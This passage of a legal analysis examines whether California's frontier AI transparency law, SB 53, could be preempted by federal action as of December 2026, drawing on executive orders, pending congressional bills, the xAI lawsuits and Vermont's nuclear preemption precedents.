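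Worker protection is narrower still. The new rules cover an AI company's safety staff, not its employees in general, and they protect reports about catastrophic danger or violations of the act. They give those staff rights against their employers, but mainly so that the state can learn about dangers it would otherwise miss.

### The purpose stated in the law

SB 53's short title refers to transparency. Its clearest statement of intent is in the last finding, where the legislature declares that it intends "to create more transparency" and adds that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Read alone, that sentence could support an argument that SB 53 is an information law and leaves safety to the companies.

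The other findings make that argument difficult. Legislators did soften one of them between July and September. The July draft cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks if developers were careless, and the enacted version says only that "there is concern" about this. The committee's list of amendments does not mention the change. But both versions name the same dangers: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Vermont's committee, by contrast, removed high-level nuclear waste from the findings of Act 74.

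Legislators also added findings more explicit about safety than anything in the July draft. One calls for mandatory reporting to ensure "necessary transparency and protection of the public". Another says prompt incident reports are essential for informing public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

A third new finding cites the working group's report and "testimony from legislative hearings" on how AI's growing abilities could lead to catastrophe, a risk "which this act aims to address". SB 53 therefore states its safety purpose in its text and names the hearings as part of the basis for it.

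## Whether SB 53 could be struck down on its legislative record

California's legislators declared in SB 53's findings that the act aims to address a risk of catastrophe. That declaration does not hurt SB 53 at present, because Congress has not reserved the safety of AI models to the federal government. States may ordinarily legislate to protect their residents' lives and property, so there is nothing improper about a senator saying on video that a bill is about safety. A comparable declaration about radiation would probably get a state law on reactors struck down. Vermont's legislators' statements counted against their state only because the Atomic Energy Act had already taken radiological safety away from the states. To use California's hearings in the same way, a challenger would need a federal statute that does something similar for frontier AI, and none exists as of early December 2026.

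### The federal position in December 2026

President Trump has tried for a year to restrain state AI laws without a statute. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would displace a law like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that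 none of these measures is a statute.

That matters because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, and a president's policy is none of these. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), a case about workers who used other people's identities, the Supreme Court wrote that any federal restriction that overrides state law must come from the Constitution or a valid statute. It had applied the same idea to a president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to carry out an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the justices held that the president could not by himself bind the state to the ruling.

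An executive order can displace state law if Congress has given the president power over the subject. In 1974 the Supreme Court let an order on labour relations in the federal workforce override Virginia's libel law, because the president had issued it under statutory authority. No statute gives the president comparable authority over what frontier developers must disclose. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14365 directed White House officials to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, which suggests that the president lacks this authority.

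A company's best precedent for preemption without a federal statute is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a California disclosure law. The state had ordered insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, and the Supreme Court struck the law down because it interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments over Holocaust-era claims. If a president made an international agreement on frontier AI, a developer could argue that SB 53's reports interfered with it. But the 2025 order sets domestic policy, and in *Medellín* the Court described the earlier claims-settlement cases as a narrow group.

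The FTC's theory is weak for a different reason. Agency regulations can preempt state law when Congress has delegated the necessary power, but a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preamble to a rule, that its approvals overrode state lawsuits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the FTC in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law at all. Even if the FTC were right, its theory is conflict preemption, so a court would compare what the federal and state rules require of a company and would have little reason to ask why legislators voted for either.

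### Bills in Congress

The leading House proposals come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would have overridden state law for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Mitchell describes the override's target as state limits on AI development. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in a commentary that Congress should reject the draft as written but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

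In July the two members turned one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and report serious incidents. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill borrows much of SB 53's vocabulary and defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage thresholds.

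Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks, or of related test results and model characteristics;
- assessment or auditing by outsiders of how a developer handles those risks;
- reports to a government body about safety or security incidents.

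States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI systems, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases of AI. The result under section 9 would not depend on a state's reasons for passing a law. A developer would only have to show that SB 53 imposes an obligation on the list, and the statute's text proves that without evidence from a hearing.

The word "new" could cause a dispute. Most of SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so California might argue that its obligations would not be new when Congress acted. A developer would answer that the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them. It would also cite the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which names SB 53 and laws from New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. Courts might well consult legislative history to decide what "new"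 means, but they would use the federal bill's history, not SB 53's.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, with no further action listed by September. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stand. That would reverse the effect of section 9 on much of SB 53. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let federal officials block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to start again in a House with a Democratic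 majority.

### Suits over state AI laws

Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 by early December 2026, so its legislators' statements are not before a judge. The closest case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it on 29 December 2025. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists claims of compelled speech, taking of property and vagueness, but not preemption. A federal judge in the Central District of California refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The case has since reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists an outside brief from July.

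Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls AB 2013 modest on its face but says the suit is worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeal ruling could nullify transparency laws already in force. SB 53 would be an obvious candidate for such a challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule requiring online businesses to write reports on the risks their services posed to children, because it probably compelled speech unlawfully.

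Statements about safety would mostly help California in a free-speech case. A state that compels speech needs an interest important enough to justify it, and preventing mass casualties is among the most important a state can have. California's lawyers would want to quote the same committee analyses that a challenger would quote in a preemption case. They would still have to show that the required reports serve that interest without compelling more speech than the law allows.

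The federal government's most prominent intervention also did not test preemption. xAI sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the Justice Department's statement did not mention the new task force, and that the Commerce Department had not yet published its list of "onerous" state laws, due by 11 March. HR Dive (2026) reported that a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on it.

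### Four imagined federal laws

The value of SB 53's hearing record therefore depends on a law that Congress has not written. Four possible versions produce very different results:

- A purpose-based licence. Nobody may train or release a frontier model without federal permission, but states may regulate "for purposes other than protection against catastrophic risk from AI". This copies the savings clause in the Atomic Energy Act.
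- A silent licence. The same permission is necessary, but Congress does not mention state law.
- A listed ban. Congress forbids state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.
- A disclosure floor. Congress requires certain disclosures and lets states demand more, roughly as Trahan proposed in November.

The table applies each of them to SB 53, following the Vermont case's order of analysis: the text, then how well the stated aims match the likely effects, then the recordings.

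| SB 53 provision | Purpose-based licence | Silent licence | Listed ban | Disclosure floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | Falls on the text | Depends on how wide a field the court infers, and on effect | Duty to publish falls on the text; duty to follow is arguable | Stands if at least as strict |
| Basic report with each new model | Hearing record could decide | Probably stands, because it has little effect on safety decisions | Stands unless the information relates to catastrophic risk | Stands if at least as strict |
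| Incident reports and risk summaries for the state | Falls on the text | Depends on how wide a field the court infers | Falls on the text | Stands if at least as strict |
| Whistleblower protection | Hearing record could decide | Probably stands, for the same reason as the basic report | Stands, because it is not on the list | Stands, because it is outside the federal subject |
| CalCompute | Stands, because it regulates no developer | Stands | Stands | Stands |

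The hearings could decide two of the twenty results, both under the purpose-based licence. Even under that licence, a judge would strike down SB 53's framework and incident rules before reaching the recordings, because the statute defines those rules by reference to catastrophic risk. California could point to the finding that transparency promotes competition and public trust. But the law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from public records requests, and confidential reports do little for public trust. This mismatch between the stated purpose and the law's provisions would hurt California's case, as the economics of a merchant generator hurt Vermont's.

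The two doubtful provisions have plausible purposes other than preventing a catastrophe. A basic report tells customers what a model is for and what restrictions apply to its use. Whistleblower rules protect employees from retaliation, and states have long regulated employment. The whistleblower's claim in *English* survived, though that claim relied on a general rule and SB 53 specifically covers the safety staff of AI companies.

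The committee papers would probably lead a judge to rule against California on the whistleblower rules, because they show that staff and outside supporters valued these employees mainly as a source of warnings about danger. The outcome for the basic report would depend largely on whether the judge looked for the purpose of that one duty or of the whole act. The Second Circuit treated Act 160 largely as a unit but examined parts of Act 74 separately. The clearest statements of purpose in California's papers describe the bill as a whole, so they would be less useful to a judge who examined each provision separately.

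Under the silent licence, a court would have to infer how much Congress meant to reserve. A developer could cite *Arizona v. United States* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that federal rules on registering foreigners left no room even for matching state rules. California could answer that federal licences often coexist with state law, as drug approvals do. Legislators' motives would matter little, if at all. Ginsburg and the justices who joined her in the uranium case based the inquiry into purpose on the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, and the silent licence would not mention purpose.

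SB 53's effect would matter more than its legislative record. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing a model with some dangerous ability, and federal officials then license that release. California could seek a penalty for conduct the licence allowed. The state would reply that SB 53 lets the company revise its framework if it publishes a justification, so the company can obey both governments. The nuclear cases do not settle whether an obligation that a company writes for itself, and can rewrite, has a "direct and substantial" effect on its safety decisions.

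The duty to follow the framework is the hardest item to classify under the July bill's listed ban. The ban covers disclosure, and following a framework is different from disclosing one. But without a valid state duty to publish, California would have no framework of its own to enforce, except perhaps one that a company kept online voluntarily. A developer would also point out that the ban covers obligations "with respect to" disclosure, which is broader than disclosure itself.

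A federal disclosure floor would let states keep more protective laws, but it can be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective, and transcripts of California's legislative debates would not help courts do so. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act text introduced in the House of Representatives instead covers those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up with $2 billion in spending and $100 million in revenue over that time would be subject to the federal duties but not California's heavier ones. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in development spending over three years would be subject to California's heavier duties but not the federal ones. Because neither law is more protective in every respect, Congress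 would have to say whether courts should compare whole acts or single provisions.

### Motive in the Ninth Circuit

A company would normally bring its federal challenge in a federal trial court in California. Appeals would go to the Ninth Circuit, where the Vermont decision is persuasive but not binding. The Ninth Circuit's most useful case on legislators' motives is *Puente Arizona v. Arpaio* (2016). In 2007 and 2008, Arizona widened its identity theft laws to cover people who used a false identity to get work. An immigrant advocacy group sued, arguing that the state was really regulating the employment of unauthorised immigrants, which federal law controls. The trial judge agreed, partly because of the legislative history, and blocked the laws.

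The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction. It acknowledged that some of the history showed an aim to deter unauthorised immigrants. But the text applied to everyone, including US citizens, so the laws had many lawful uses and a facial challenge failed. The Second Circuit, by contrast, had held in reviewing Act 160 that a law passed for a forbidden purpose has no lawful uses. Vermont might therefore have done better in the Ninth Circuit, since its statute was neutral on its face and most of the damaging evidence was on tape.

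*Puente* would help California less. Arizona won because the immigration purpose did not appear in the statute's text, whereas SB 53's safety purpose appears in its findings and definitions. The ruling would help California mainly by making a facial challenge harder. If some applications of the basic reporting rule have nothing to do with catastrophe, a court following *Puente* could leave the rule in place and wait for a developer to challenge a particular application.

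The Ninth Circuit has looked behind a state's stated reasons for a law in other fields. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide more time to sue insurers. The court concluded that the law's "real purpose" was to provide a friendly forum for people harmed by events abroad, which intruded on foreign affairs. But it could infer that purpose largely from the law's terms, which singled out one group of victims, so it did not need a senator to have admitted it.

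A trucking case, *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2009), is closer to the purpose-based licence. Federal law displaces most local rules on trucking companies but spares genuine safety rules, so the court asked whether safety had really motivated two ports to impose new conditions on truckers. A safety purpose would have saved those conditions. Together with *Puente*, the case suggests that the Ninth Circuit will investigate purpose when Congress makes it the test but is reluctant to do so otherwise. The federal immigration statute in *Puente* had no clause like section 2021(k), so a challenger who could rely on such a clause could fairly argue that *Puente* does not apply.

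### How well the Vermont comparison fits

A challenger would argue that California's purpose is easier to prove than Vermont's, because California's legislators put the word "safety" in the statute and a company could simply quote the findings. Vermont's senators had looked for another word, and proving their purpose took a trial and more than a hundred recordings. The Second Circuit never held that a state must have hidden its purpose for its law to be preempted. If Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government, stating a safety purpose openly would not protect the law.

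California could reply that the legislators' concealment mattered a great deal in the Vermont opinion. It gave the court a reason to distrust Vermont's economic aims and to read ambiguous remarks against the state. A judge has less reason to suspect that SB 53's other aims are a pretext, because nobody thought the act needed one. This reply has some force for the whistleblower rules and the basic reports, where a court would have to weigh mixed purposes, but almost no force for the provisions that the statute itself ties to catastrophic risk.

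The timing is a more substantial difference. Congress had regulated nuclear safety for half a century when Vermont passed Act 160, so a legislator who spoke of radiation knew, or soon learned from counsel, that states could not regulate radiation safety. In 2025 no federal statute reserved AI safety to the federal government, so California's legislators were using an ordinary state power. It seems unfair to treat their words as proof that they intruded on a field that Congress might reserve later.

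Unfairness is a weak legal argument, though, because preemption determines which law applies now and doesn't punish legislators for bad faith. Congress can displace state laws that were valid when passed. The federal statute on employee benefit plans did this in 1974 by overriding state laws that "may now or hereafter relate to" such plans. A purpose-based licence could have the same reach.

Even so, the timing affects what the record can prove. Nobody in Sacramento had a legal reason to avoid talking about safety, so the statements about it are probably sincere, and a judge could trust them more than Vermont's coached remarks about economics. The lack of much discussion of consumers or employees proves little, because legislators who could lawfully vote for a bill to prevent disasters had no need to list their other reasons. California could also pass the same text again after a federal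 law took effect, with a better record of its permitted aims. A court would then have to choose between the 2025 hearings and the new ones, which is the problem of identical laws with different histories that Justice Kagan raised in the uranium case.

SB 53 is also less restrictive than Vermont's Act 160. Act 160 would have closed a reactor if legislators never voted, and the Second Circuit counted that against Vermont. Under SB 53, a developer needs no state permission to train or release a model, so legislative inaction wouldn't stop it. The attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, and the company can defend itself in court.

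A challenger would answer that a state can regulate safety without shutting anything down. Vermont's cask requirements let the reactor run, and even Judge Carney thought federal law clearly preempted them. SB 53's duty to follow a framework also affects conduct, since a company cannot drop safeguards it has promised without changing the published framework. California has the stronger argument on information about a model's uses. The two sides are more evenly matched on the framework, because the state chooses none of the safeguards but can penalise a company for abandoning them.

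### What would survive a partial defeat

A successful challenge would not necessarily invalidate the whole act. Federal courts apply state law when they decide whether the rest of a state statute survives the loss of one part. California's courts ask whether the remaining text makes sense grammatically, whether it can work independently, and whether the legislature would have adopted it had it foreseen the loss. SB 53 has a severability clause, which normally creates a presumption in favour of keeping what remains.

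CalCompute passes easily because it is in a separate part of California's codes and a plan for public computing doesn't depend on anyone filing a risk report. The whistleblower rules are a harder case because they protect employees who report violations of the transparency duties as well as those who report catastrophic dangers. If the transparency duties were struck down, the first protection would have little left to cover, but the rules could still protect employees who report dangers.

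The legislative record would help California show what legislators would have adopted. The Senate voted without opposition for an early version of SB 53 that contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, which is unusually direct evidence that senators wanted those provisions even without the rest. The Assembly never held a floor vote on the smaller bill, so for that house the state would have to rely on the severability clause and the vote for the complete act.
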